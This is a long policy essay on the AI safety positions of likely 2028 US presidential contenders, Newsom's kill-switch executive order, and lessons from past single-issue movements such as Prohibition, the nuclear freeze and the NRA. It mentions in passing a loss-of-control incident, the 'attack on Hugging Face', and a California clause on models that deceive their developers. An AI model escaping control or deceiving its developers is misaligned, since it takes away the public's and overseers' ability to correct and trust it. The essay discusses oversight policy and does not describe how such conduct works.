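| Mark Kelly (D), senator from Arizona | Joined the first calls for legislation after Jacob Coxon's warning (September 2026) | Wants AI companies to pay into a fund for displaced workers (September 2026) | Announced a bill to create that fund (September 2026) |

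The Democrats all want government to act on AI, but their proposals differ widely on who would make the decisions. Shapiro wants independent oversight, which might still let a company decide when to release a model. Buttigieg compares AI with nuclear power and aviation, where operators cannot start without the government's permission. Ocasio-Cortez co-sponsored a much stricter bill, which would ban AI that exceeds human abilities in most domains or could disempower humanity. It would also pause all advanced development until a new federal regulator had written its rules and begun reviewing models.

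Some candidates' older records are more informative than their recent speeches. Few contenders have run a safety agency, but Buttigieg oversaw the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration when it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. AI safety advocates want a similar duty to report AI incidents. Harris spoke about catastrophic risk in London in November 2023, before most of her rivals did, and argued that existential danger also included present harms, such as an old man losing his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm. The Biden administration usually took this approach, which some advocates thought spread attention too thinly.

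### Answers to the September warnings

Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Within a day, at least 22 elected officials, mostly Democrats, had responded by calling for legislation. They included Pritzker, Kelly, Ro Khanna and Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut, who said regulation could let the research continue "in a way that doesn't destroy us". Newsom issued a statement about California's AI laws on 9 September. Buttigieg, who holds no office, appeared on NBC's *Meet the Press* that Sunday.

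Shapiro responded later, on 17 September, with a whole speech on AI. He called for federal rules that would "prioritize safety above all else", as Colvin reported, and admitted that no state could regulate a global technology alone. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona, another possible contender, called AI "a true existential threat" and asked the Republican leadership for a select committee. Only a month earlier, most of the likely candidates had avoided commenting on Sanders's call for a pause.

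These quick replies show that the contenders expected questions about AI and wanted to have an answer ready. They are weaker evidence of what any of them would do as president, since calling for legislation in a Congress run by the other party carries no political risk. Advocates should give more weight to positions that could lose a candidate support. Shapiro had spent 2025 bringing data centres to Pennsylvania, so he annoyed people he had recently courted when he said that responsible policy might require slowing advanced AI. He was also following his voters. Stokel-Walker cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from election day in which 42% of registered voters called limiting data centre construction very important or their most important issue.

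Alex Bores noticed that September that many governors who had been calling on Washington to act were now working on their own rules. Wes Moore of Maryland, for example, set out a framework for protecting workers and children, and NBC Palm Springs reports that he wants humans to stay in control of increasingly autonomous systems. Advocates can judge governors on what they sign, which makes them easier to assess than senators in the minority.

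### Newsom, from veto to kill switch

Newsom has the longest record on AI safety of anyone in the table. Most of the leading American AI companies are in California, and its legislature has repeatedly sent him AI bills. One of them, SB 1047, reached him in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors, and be able to shut down every copy of the model they controlled. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose violation caused serious harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

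Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out models by size and cost, when a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He also wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. OpenAI, Meta and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had opposed the bill.

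Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, also by Scott Wiener, which followed much of a report published in the meantime by academics whom Newsom had asked for advice. Like SB 1047, SB 53 identifies frontier models by the amount of computing used to train them, with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 can't have been decisive. The new bill dropped the audits, the shutdown requirement and the broader liability. Newsom was evidently much more willing to make companies disclose what they were doing than to let the state control it.

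He went back to the discarded ideas on 18 September 2026. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, describes his executive order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, and CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) makes clear that the order does not yet require a shutoff. It speeds up two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on third-party oversight and independent audits. It also asks experts whether California should go further. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists the proposals:

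- Frontier companies would have an independent verification organisation working inside their laboratories.
- Independent verifiers would check the safety frameworks and risk assessments that companies already file with the state.
- Frontier models would need a kill switch, and a verifier would keep testing that it worked.
- Companies would have to report loss-of-control incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face.

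The last proposal would close a gap in SB 53, which counts loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. Another clause covers models that deceive their developers, but a company that lost control of its agents might still not have to tell the state.

The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026) quotes Newsom's complaint that Washington had done nothing "when AI CEOs themselves are begging for regulation". Five days after signing the order, he named the experts who would help carry it out in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). State agencies had until 16 November to report. The agencies' advisers recommend, among other things, letting state officials limit the most dangerous AI development. Newsom leaves office in early January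 2027, so he can campaign on the recommendations without having signed them into law or fought the companies over them.

The Hugging Face attack may have changed Newsom's mind, as it changed many people's. He may also have wanted something to show Democratic primary voters. Either way, his record is fairly consistent. He vetoed strict rules when much of the industry opposed them, signed mild ones when the opposition eased, and reopened the strict ones after company heads asked for regulation. As president, he would probably sign a safety law that Congress passed with some industry support. His record gives less reason to think he would fight for one the industry opposed.

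### Vance and the warnings he distrusts

Vance suspected AI companies' motives before he became vice president. At a Senate hearing in July 2024, he worried that large companies' talk of danger would push Congress into rules that protected them from competitors. He repeated this view at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, where he said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. Restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents", he said, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that he also said "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future.

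Vance is aware of the arguments for alarm about AI. In May 2025 he told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes human control. When Douthat asked whether the US might have to pause AI development, he said he did not know, because China might continue. A year later he told Air Force Academy graduates that he worried most about how AI would change warfare. International Business Times UK's *JD Vance Tells Air Force Grads They Can't Boo Him* reports that he praised Pope Leo XIV for insisting that people must make the moral decisions.

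Vance made his "Trojan horse" remark to reporters on 14 September 2026. He also told them that the administration was concerned about AI and wanted to "regulate smartly", and that Congress and the White House should agree on any rules so that they would last, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026). In a fuller explanation to the New York Post the same day, he said he suspected that companies wanted regulation that would shield them from antitrust law, according to Arvinte's *Vance pune capăt nebuniei cu „AI care va distruge omenirea”* (2026). Vance saw no evidence that AI would destroy human life, and was much more worried about surveillance and inequality.

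Vance then went on the *All-In* podcast and called on AI companies to restrain themselves voluntarily, but offered no way to force a company to stop. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he told them, in remarks quoted by Townhall's *Big AI's Regulatory Push Has a Second Target* (2026). Few Democrats had put it so bluntly, and out of context the line sounds like a demand from the safety movement. He also told the companies to give other businesses the tools to defend themselves against AI hacking.

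His warning about workers on 1 December is a smaller change from his Paris speech than it looks. In Paris he said that AI would "never replace human beings" and that industry leaders who feared it would replace workers missed the point, while at Samford he said that robots "could turn us into wage slaves in our own country". But he had also promised in Paris to "always center American workers in our AI policy", a pledge that Frazier (2025), in *A Pro-Worker AI Agenda*, thought the press had neglected, and he still denies that robots will take every job. In 2025 he expected AI to raise wages if government stayed out of the way, but by the end of 2026 he was warning that the gains could go to very few people.

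Vance also spoke about control at Samford. He told the students that God gave dominion over the earth to man and "not a machine", and that AI would be fine on the condition that "man must be in control of the robots". The New Republic's *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address*, a hostile account that quotes him at length, reports that he then asked Congress for a law to protect free speech from AI. Such a law would do little to keep people in control of AI.

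Vice presidents have little power of their own, so Vance has taken few actions that can be compared with these words. The administration he serves called fears of AI a hoax in September, three months after forcing Anthropic to withdraw two models. His best-documented intervention helped a technology executive get his job back. Advocates would probably have a better chance of persuading Vance if they talked about concentrated corporate power rather than extinction, and sent someone other than Anthropic. He might consider rules that applied to the largest companies and exempted small developers, since that would answer the objection he has made since 2024.

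### The Nvidia hearing

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026, amid questions about national security and China. The board reinstated him later that month after pressure from Trump. According to a Reuters newsletter carried by Boursorama, Vance played a prominent part in his return. In the first week of December, Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee, where members of both parties asked how Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China despite export restrictions.

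Two possible Democratic contenders used the hearing to attack the administration. Gallego accused Huang of putting money ahead of national security, and Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia asked whether rich executives got special treatment. Neither criticism required a position on how to regulate AI models. The hearing may still help safety advocates, because Trump's main argument against slowing down is that China would get ahead, and his administration intervened on behalf of a company whose chips had reached China illegally, which makes that argument harder to defend. Democrats can now present themselves as tough on both China and AI companies.

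Vance is in a more awkward position. Wealthy Silicon Valley investors helped launch his career, and the working-class voters he hopes to inherit from Trump are among those he says AI could impoverish. He gave his "wage slaves" speech the same week senators questioned the executive he had helped.

### Is the issue dividing by party?

When the Pew Research Center first asked in 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. By 2025 the parties were level, and in Pew's June 2026 poll Democrats were more likely to say so. Colvin describes a growing divide, with Democrats becoming more alarmed over the last few years and Republicans less so.

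The parties are still much closer on AI than on most contested issues. In a September AP-NORC poll, most Republicans said AI was developing too fast, even though their president had spent the previous two weeks mocking that opinion. In the same poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party on AI, so many voters could still come to associate AI safety with either party or with neither.

Elected Republicans disagree publicly about AI regulation. In 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee ended the attempt to ban state AI laws by withdrawing her support, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous*. She said Congress could not stop states from protecting their citizens until it had passed protections of its own. That September, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal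 in proposing that developers submit advanced models to a federal evaluation programme before deploying them. In December, DeSantis objected that an executive order could not override state legislation.

The midterm defeat has strengthened these Republicans' case. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas, has published an essay called *Republicans can help America win the AI race safely*. Vance told his Samford audience that voters had punished Republicans who seemed "indifferent to their struggles", though he had earlier blamed the losses mainly on the Iran war. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, said that same week that the rapid development of AI would help decide who becomes the favourite for 2028. Sanders was meanwhile telling the Senate that AI was a national emergency, and he and Bannon agree on a surprising amount about AI.

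Democrats also disagree about what the danger is. Ocasio-Cortez co-sponsored the superintelligence ban but warned her supporters that billionaires wanted them to fear robots when they should fear the billionaires. Kelly and Gallego talk mostly about displaced workers, and Gallego wants a public jobs programme modelled on the New Deal, funded by taxes on technology companies. A Democratic president could satisfy much of the party with taxes and job programmes while barely regulating frontier models.

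### How climate change became a party issue

Climate change once concerned both parties. George H. W. Bush promised in his 1988 campaign to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect", and he signed the United Nations climate convention in 1992. The sociologists Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright used Gallup polls to trace the parties' later split in *A Widening Gap* (2008). In the late 1990s, roughly half of each party's supporters believed that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, after the scientific evidence had grown stronger, about three-quarters of Democrats believed this, but only about four in ten Republicans did.

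The political scientist John Zaller described how this can happen in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). Most people don't have time to study policy, so they pick up arguments from politicians and commentators. They tend to accept those from their own side and resist the rest. When leaders of both parties agree, voters who follow politics closely move in the same direction whatever their party. When leaders disagree, these voters divide along party lines first, because they know their own side's position. McCright and Dunlap later found this pattern in climate opinion, where concern rose with education among Democrats but not among Republicans.

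A party's endorsement can outweigh the content of a policy. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed students a welfare proposal that was either generous or harsh, and told them which party supported it. Liberal students backed the harsh plan if they thought Democrats did, and conservatives backed the generous one if they thought Republicans did. The students believed they had judged the proposals on their merits.

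Real public debates are messier than experiments, but the debate over climate change offers similar evidence. In *Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (2012), Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins combined 74 surveys of public concern about climate change from 2002 to 2010. Signals from political leaders and the state of the economy had the largest effects on concern. Extreme weather had no measurable effect, and giving the public scientific information had very little. This is worrying for AI safety advocates who are counting on more incidents to persuade people.

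*Party Cues in the News* (2021), by Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, suggests that having sympathetic politicians speak up as often as possible can backfire. They examined decades of news coverage and found many more messages about climate change from Democratic politicians than from sceptical Republicans. Republican voters' doubts tended to follow the Democratic messages, as if these voters had learned what to reject by listening to the other side. If that is right, the rush of Democratic contenders in September 2026 may have helped to turn some Republicans away from AI safety, though Trump was also giving them a cue at the time.

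Trump calls AI fears a hoax, the word he has long used about climate change. But the comparison is imperfect, because oil companies spent years casting doubt on the danger of their product, whereas several heads of AI companies have publicly warned about theirs. Data centres have also given many Republican voters a personal reason to distrust the industry. The shift in Pew's polls may simply reflect that people worry less about a technology when their own party runs the government. If so, Republican concern could recover after a Democratic victory in 2028.

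Republican voters will also get new cues in 2027, when their candidates start arguing with one another. A Republican nominee who took the risk of losing control of AI seriously could do more to keep the issue bipartisan than speeches by Democrats.

### Both parties or one?

Advocates who want to stay bipartisan argue first that no realistic Democratic majority could get a law restricting AI models past a Senate filibuster. A Republican may also win in 2028, and would have little reason to listen to a movement that had spent two years campaigning for Democrats. The research on cues also supports this approach, since Republican voters who hear Hawley or DeSantis describe a danger can agree without feeling disloyal.

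The usual reply is that bipartisanship on AI has so far worked best for blocking measures. Ninety-nine senators voted to let states keep their AI laws, but Congress has passed nothing that would stop a company from training a dangerous model. Politicians can also use negotiations to delay. Democrats spent months of 2009 bargaining with Republican senators over health care and changed their bill, but got no Republican votes on final passage. Advocates who expect transformative AI within a few years are understandably reluctant to spend one of those years on similar negotiations.

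Others would therefore work mainly through the Democrats. *A Theory of Political Parties* (2012), by Kathleen Bawn and colleagues, treats parties as coalitions of interest groups and activists who try to nominate people loyal to their shared agenda. A group that joins such a coalition doesn't have to persuade each politician separately, since anyone who wants the nomination has to satisfy it. The Democrats look easier to join now. Their contenders are competing over AI, three-quarters of their voters think it is moving too fast, and they will control both chambers of Congress from January.

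But one-party laws are vulnerable when the other party wins. Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, their largest climate law, without any Republican votes in 2022. Republicans repealed or cut short many of its clean energy credits in July 2025, although much of the money had been going to Republican districts. The Affordable Care Act survived, partly because millions of people would have noticed losing their insurance. An AI safety law would have no such constituency, because people don't notice when a disaster has been prevented. The climate law also avoided the filibuster by using the budget process, which would not be available for a licensing system that had little to do with taxes or spending.

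Some advocates can work inside the Democratic contest while separate groups, with Republican staff and donors, work inside the Republican one, much as Public First's two party arms already do with money. Both groups would need to ask for the same policy, even if they argued for it differently. Otherwise each party would end up with its own version of AI safety and a reason to vote against the other's. The Republican groups have the harder job, and they need to start before the candidates' positions settle. Vance has already said that man must be in control of the robots, so a voter in Iowa could reasonably ask him who will verify that control.

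## How have single-issue movements fared in national elections?

The Anti-Saloon League, which wanted to ban alcohol, rewarded and punished politicians of both parties, and got national Prohibition into the Constitution 26 years after its founding. Opponents of abortion ended up working almost entirely through the Republicans and waited 49 years for the Supreme Court to overturn *Roe v. Wade*. This comparison seems to favour working with both parties, but the country repealed Prohibition after less than 14 years, and young climate activists who worked only through the Democrats helped win a major climate law within five years.

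These movements, along with the campaigns for a nuclear freeze and for gun rights, are probably the most useful precedents for AI safety advocates. All five were single-issue movements, meaning organised campaigns that judge candidates by their position on one question. The sample is biased toward success, because historians write much more about movements that won something than about those that disappeared. Each success also has a rival explanation, in which the movement mattered less than some other event, such as a war or the death of a judge.

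### The Anti-Saloon League

The Anti-Saloon League began in Ohio in 1893 with a single demand, the abolition of alcohol. Older temperance groups had drifted into other causes. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union had taken up vegetarianism, and the Prohibition Party, which ran its own candidates, had a position on the post office, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Wayne B. Wheeler*. The League ran no candidates and judged politicians only on how they would vote on alcohol, regardless of whether they drank.

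Wayne Wheeler, the Anti-Saloon League's chief strategist, told the journalist Lincoln Steffens that he worked the way party bosses did, "with minorities". Suppose 45% of voters will support one candidate and 49% the other, whatever either says about alcohol. The remaining 6% vote only on alcohol, so they choose the winner. In a referendum on alcohol, by contrast, they would cast only 6% of the votes. A bloc can decide any race in which it is larger than the margin between the candidates among all other voters, provided its members will vote for either party.

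In Ohio, the Anti-Saloon League opposed 70 sitting legislators from both parties, nearly half the legislature, and all of them lost. It then campaigned against Governor Myron Herrick, a Republican who had won in 1903 by the largest margin in the state's history. Herrick had insisted on changes to a bill that let local voters close saloons. The League held more than 300 rallies against him in 1905, and he lost while every other Republican on the statewide ballot won. Herrick may have had weaknesses that the other Republicans didn't share, but his defeat is still better evidence of a movement's power than anything from the 2026 midterms, when Republicans were losing nationwide.

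By 1913 nearly half the area of the United States had banned alcohol sales, according to Humanities' *Going Dry* (2011), and the Anti-Saloon League began campaigning for a constitutional amendment. The House voted for one in 1914 by 197 to 190, well short of the two-thirds needed. Before the 1916 elections the League spent the equivalent of more than $50 million in a single year. Ohio State University's *Anti-Saloon League* credits the League and its allies with electing two-thirds majorities in both chambers of Congress.

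The Anti-Saloon League won the largest victory of any movement in this section without winning over a president. The 1916 presidential race was so close that the country had to wait for California's count, but the League's managers already knew on election night that they had won Congress. A constitutional amendment doesn't need the president's signature, and the required 36 states ratified the Prohibition amendment in 394 days. When Woodrow Wilson vetoed the Volstead Act, the law that enforced Prohibition, Congress overrode him.

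According to Humanities, Prohibition would have been unlikely without the First World War. The League told Americans that brewing wasted grain the country needed for food, and that the brewers were German. Smithsonian Magazine also emphasises the new income tax, since the government had depended on liquor taxes for up to 40% of its revenue until 1913. The war seems to explain only part of the League's success, because voters elected the dry Congress five months before the United States entered the war, and 23 states already had some kind of dry law. The war probably mattered most to the speed of ratification, but Congress also voted on the amendment during the war, so nobody can completely separate the war's effect from that of the League's earlier gains.

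Prohibition lasted from January 1920 to December 1933. Drinking fell at first, but smugglers and illegal bars then met the demand. *Alcohol as cultural asset* attributes repeal mainly to the Depression, when the government needed something to tax. The League had also made enemies by calling its opponents traitors during the war, and many immigrants and city-dwellers thought Prohibition was aimed at them. Congress and the states repealed it in less than ten months, even though a constitutional amendment is the hardest kind of American law to undo.

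### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, published a proposal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. American peace groups had been asking their own government to stop alone. Forsberg recalled in an interview with Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, that she told these groups most Americans would agree with them if they asked both sides to stop. AI safety advocates who want a mutual slowdown with China are making much the same assumption about public support.

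The nuclear freeze campaign planned to win over peace groups first, then large organisations such as churches and unions, then the general public, and only then to enter electoral politics. Supporters in western Massachusetts did not wait, and put the freeze on the ballot there in November 1980. It won in 59 of 62 towns. Maar notes in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that those 59 included 30 of the 33 towns Ronald Reagan carried the same day.

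In June 1982 nearly a million people demonstrated in New York for a nuclear freeze. Ten states voted on the freeze that autumn, and only Arizona rejected it. Wittner calls this the largest referendum on a single issue in American history, covering about a third of the electorate. California approved the freeze by 52% to 48%, after supporters spent about $2 million on advertising. Polls in 1983 found average support of 72%, with 20% opposed.

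The nuclear freeze movement had limited success with politicians. The House passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, but it was non-binding and left the American and Soviet governments to decide when and how to freeze their arsenals. A week later, Congress authorised money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. The Senate rejected the freeze. In 1984, all the leading Democratic presidential candidates endorsed a freeze and the party put it in its platform, but the nominee, Walter Mondale, lost 49 states.

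Reagan won about 59% of the vote. If 72% of voters supported a freeze, as in the 1983 polls, then at least 31% of voters both supported it and voted for Reagan. A large majority favored the freeze, but apparently few of them would change their vote for it. Maar also blames lukewarm Democrats, who borrowed a popular slogan and compromised on its content. Reagan had also announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed missile shield, which let him offer his own answer to the threat of nuclear war.

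Reagan's aides also tried to break up the coalition. Catholic bishops were among the most influential critics of the arms race, and some officials wanted to distract them with abortion, an issue on which they agreed with the president (Peterson, 2011, *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*). Opponents of AI regulation could likewise try to divide an alliance of unions, parents and religious conservatives, who agree about little except AI.

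Historians disagree about whether the freeze movement changed Reagan's policy, but Wittner believes it did. In April 1982, soon after senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The following year he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Reagan's national security adviser later recalled seeing the movement as a threat to the president's re-election.

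Peterson thinks Reagan treated the freeze movement as an electoral problem, and that it had lost its force before the 1984 campaign and did not influence his second term. Reagan had favoured abolishing atomic weapons as early as 1945. His main agreement with Mikhail Gorbachev, the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, supports Peterson's view. It eliminated a whole class of missiles, as Reagan had proposed in 1981. Before signing it, he had deployed such missiles in Europe, which a freeze would have stopped.

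Activists have a stronger claim to some victories in Congress. In *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*, Cortright (2022) credits a parallel campaign with helping to cut the planned number of MX missiles from 200 to 50, and the freeze campaign and its allies with ending funding for nuclear tests. Cortright led a disarmament group at the time, so he is not a neutral source, but activists could lobby the legislators who voted on these measures. The United States stopped explosive testing in 1992 and didn't resume for more than three decades. The 1987 treaty lasted until 2019.

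### The National Rifle Association

For most of its first century, the National Rifle Association (NRA) mainly taught people to shoot. At its 1977 convention, members threw out leaders who wanted to withdraw from politics. Since then it has mainly demanded that the government impose no new gun restrictions and remove some old ones. It grades legislators on their votes and shares the grades with its members. Like the League, it supported candidates from both parties for decades, including dozens of House Democrats in 2010, but almost all of those it supports now are Republicans.

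The Senate's 2013 vote on background checks is a clear example of a small group of single-issue voters defeating a large majority. In December 2012, a gunman murdered 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Around nine in ten Americans told pollsters they supported background checks on more gun sales, but in April 2013 a bill to require them got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. The National Rifle Association claimed about five million members that year, roughly 2% of American adults. The senators who voted no knew that gun owners who opposed the bill would remember the vote at the next election, while most of its supporters would not.

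The political scientist Matthew Lacombe explains in *Firepower* (2021) how the NRA created such voters. He compared decades of editorials in its magazine with letters that gun owners wrote to newspapers. The editorials described gun owners as responsible, patriotic citizens under attack, and the letter-writers came to describe themselves the same way. Many people had joined the NRA for the shooting, but over years it used its clubs, training courses and magazine to turn their hobby into a political identity, which a few weeks of television advertisements could not have done.

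There is less evidence for the NRA's reputation for deciding elections. Congress banned many assault weapons in 1994, and Democrats then lost 54 House seats, including the Speaker's. Bill Clinton gave the NRA much of the credit, but voters were also angry about taxes and his failed health plan. In a 2004 study, Christopher Kenny, Michael McBurnett and David Bordua found that NRA endorsements helped some Republican challengers in 1994 but made little difference in 1996. Politicians still feared the NRA, as many later feared the crypto industry's super PAC, Fairshake.

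The NRA may instead have succeeded because it mostly needed to stop bills, which 41 senators can usually do under Senate rules. The political scientist Amy McKay estimated that it takes 3.5 lobbyists working for a proposal to counteract one working against it. AI companies have the same advantage when they oppose a safety bill.

The gains have lasted. Congress let the assault weapons ban expire in 2004 and protected gun makers from most lawsuits in 2005. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled five to four in *District of Columbia v. Heller* that individuals have a constitutional right to keep a gun at home, and in 2022 it extended that right to carrying guns in public. The NRA deserves only part of the credit for *Heller*, since libertarian lawyers brought the case and the NRA at first tried to stop it. A corruption scandal has since badly weakened the organisation, but judges still enforce the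 right.

### The anti-abortion movement

After the Supreme Court established a constitutional right to abortion in *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, opponents demanded a constitutional amendment to reverse it. Their best result in the Senate was 49 votes in 1983, well short of the 67 they needed. They had more success with a narrower law, the Hyde Amendment of 1976, which stops most federal health money from paying for abortions. Over time they turned to the courts and tried to elect presidents who would appoint sympathetic judges.

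Early anti-abortion activists were often Catholic Democrats who saw protecting the fetus as part of a liberal concern for the weak, as the historian Daniel K. Williams describes in *Defenders of the Unborn* (2016). Greg Adams's *Abortion* (1997) traced the parties' later split, in which members of Congress divided first and ordinary voters followed gradually. Voters later followed Congress in much the same way on climate change.

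By 1980 the Republican platform called for judges who respected "the sanctity of innocent human life". Republicans then held the White House for twelve years and appointed five new justices, but three of the five voted in 1992 to preserve the core of *Roe*. Anti-abortion activists concluded that a president's general sympathy was not enough and that they needed to know who the judges would be.

Donald Trump had once described himself as pro-choice, and many religious conservatives distrusted him. During the 2016 campaign, he published a list of possible Supreme Court nominees and promised anti-abortion leaders in writing that he would appoint justices who shared their view. About a fifth of registered voters told Gallup that year that they would vote only for a candidate who agreed with them on abortion. In the exit polls, 21% of voters called Supreme Court appointments the most important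 factor in their choice, and they favoured Trump by 56% to 41%. All three justices he appointed voted to overturn *Roe* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* in June 2022.

Luck played a large part. Justice Antonin Scalia died in an election year, and Senate Republicans kept his seat empty until Trump could fill it. Trump won the presidency by about 78,000 votes across three states. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg died less than seven weeks before he lost the next election. Another explanation gives more credit to lawyers than to voters. Steven Teles shows in *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008) how conservatives spent decades building organisations such as the Federalist Society, which trained and connected future judges. Voters gave Trump a reason to promise conservative justices, and he could choose them from the network these lawyers had built.

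*Dobbs* still stands, but it has given the anti-abortion movement less than it hoped for. The ruling let states ban abortion without requiring them to, and 59% of voters in conservative Kansas rejected an anti-abortion amendment six weeks later. In 2024, voters in seven of ten states approved measures to protect abortion rights. The number of abortions nationwide rose in the two years after the ruling, partly because women could get abortion pills by mail. The Republican Party dropped its call for national limits from its 2024 platform. Over half a century, the movement had won over one party and a handful of judges without persuading most of the country.

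### Climate activists and the Inflation Reduction Act

The Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group founded in 2017, demanded a Green New Deal, a large public programme to replace fossil fuels and create jobs. It worked inside the Democratic Party. In November 2018 its members occupied Nancy Pelosi's office and spent the next year pressing presidential candidates to adopt the plan. Sunrise gave Joe Biden's climate policy an F and endorsed Bernie Sanders.

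Biden won the nomination, but he needed Sanders's supporters to turn out in November. The two men set up joint policy groups, and the climate group included Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Sunrise's director, Varshini Prakash. Biden had proposed $1.7 trillion in climate spending over ten years. In July 2020 he raised this to $2 trillion over four years, roughly tripling the annual amount, and set a target of carbon-free electricity by 2035.

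President Biden signed the Inflation Reduction Act in August 2022. It included about $370 billion for energy and climate, mostly in tax credits for people and companies that bought or built clean technology. The Senate split 50–50, and Vice President Kamala Harris cast the deciding vote. Senator Joe Manchin, a Democrat from coal-producing West Virginia, had already forced his party to drop a programme that would have penalised electricity companies for switching to clean power too slowly.

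Few people voted on climate alone. In AP VoteCast, a large survey of the 2020 electorate, about 4% called it the country's most important problem, and most of them were never going to support Trump. Democrats won their Senate majority only by winning two very close runoffs in Georgia in January 2021. Many Democrats also wanted to build batteries and solar panels in America to compete with China, so perhaps a Democratic president with that majority would have passed a law similar to the Inflation Reduction Act without the Sunrise Movement.

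An earlier failure suggests that the activists did matter. In 2009 the House passed a bill to cap carbon emissions, but the Senate never voted on it. In *Naming the Problem* (2013), the political scientist Theda Skocpol blamed the environmental groups' strategy of negotiating a compromise with large companies in Washington without a network around the country that could press hesitant senators. Ten years later, Democratic candidates were competing for activists' approval. Sunrise probably made climate a higher priority for Biden, but Manchin decided what could pass.

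In July 2025, less than three years after the Inflation Reduction Act became law, Republicans cut much of it. The Senate split 50–50, as it had in 2022, and Vice President JD Vance cast the deciding vote. The cuts ended tax credits for electric cars that September. To qualify for credits, most new wind and solar projects had to begin construction within a year or be running by the end of 2027. Credits for nuclear power and batteries largely survived.

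### Why some gains lasted

The table counts presidential elections from each movement's start to its main gain. The starting dates are debatable because people had campaigned against alcohol since the 1820s and against fossil fuels for decades before Sunrise existed.

| Movement | Committed bloc of voters | Parties it worked through | Form of the main gain | Presidential elections needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
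| Anti-Saloon League | Yes, mainly churchgoers | Both | Constitutional amendment | 6 (1893–1919) |
| Nuclear freeze | Little sign of one | Both at first, mainly Democrats by 1984 | Treaty and funding cuts, with disputed credit | 2 (1980–1987) |
| National Rifle Association | Yes, gun owners | Both, later Republicans | Court rulings and blocked bills | 7 (1977–2008) |
| Anti-abortion movement | Yes, mainly religious conservatives | Both at first, later Republicans | Court ruling | 12 (1973–2022) |
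| Climate activists | Small, almost all Democrats | Democrats | Ordinary statute | 1 (2017–2022) |

The three movements with committed voters could keep punishing politicians after public attention had moved on. They also didn't have to recruit those voters one by one, because churches already met every week and gun owners already belonged to clubs. Many churches supported the freeze too, but their members had other reasons to choose a president, and most did not make their vote depend on the freeze.

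Whether a movement worked with one party or both mattered less than one might expect. The Anti-Saloon League could work with both because both were divided over banning alcohol. Gun and abortion activists gained a great deal after settling in one party. Their loyalty was risky because a party can neglect a group whose members will never vote for the other side, as Paul Frymer's *Uneasy Alliances* (1999) describes in its study of Black voters and the Democrats. Anti-abortion voters avoided this neglect in 2016 because Trump needed them to turn out and could not take them for granted. Climate activists had similar leverage over Biden in 2020.

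Courts have protected gains better than Congress has. Federal judges serve for life, and only a later court or a constitutional amendment can reverse a constitutional ruling. *Roe* lasted 49 years against determined opposition. Prohibition shows that even a constitutional amendment needs continued public support, especially if it requires people to change their daily habits. The 1987 treaty lasted 31 years partly because both governments wanted it for most of that time.

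### What AI safety shares with them, and what it lacks

The AI safety movement looks most like the nuclear freeze movement. A large majority supports it in polls, its subject is frightening, and well-known experts say the danger is real. Its advocates also want two rival governments to stop together. So far, it has no demonstrated bloc of people who vote on the issue. If that doesn't change, advocates could win the endorsement of every Democratic candidate in 2028, as the freeze did in 1984, and get very little from it.

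Even a small bloc of voters could matter in a primary. In New Hampshire's 2020 Democratic primary, Sanders beat Pete Buttigieg by about 4,000 votes out of nearly 300,000. A bloc of 5,000 people willing to vote for either man, depending on his AI policy, could have decided the winner. Recruiting that many in one state would be hard for a movement whose members mostly write papers and give money. In Pittsburgh, organisers have brought two unions, each with about 1,000 members, into an AI safety coalition, though a union's endorsement doesn't commit its members' votes.

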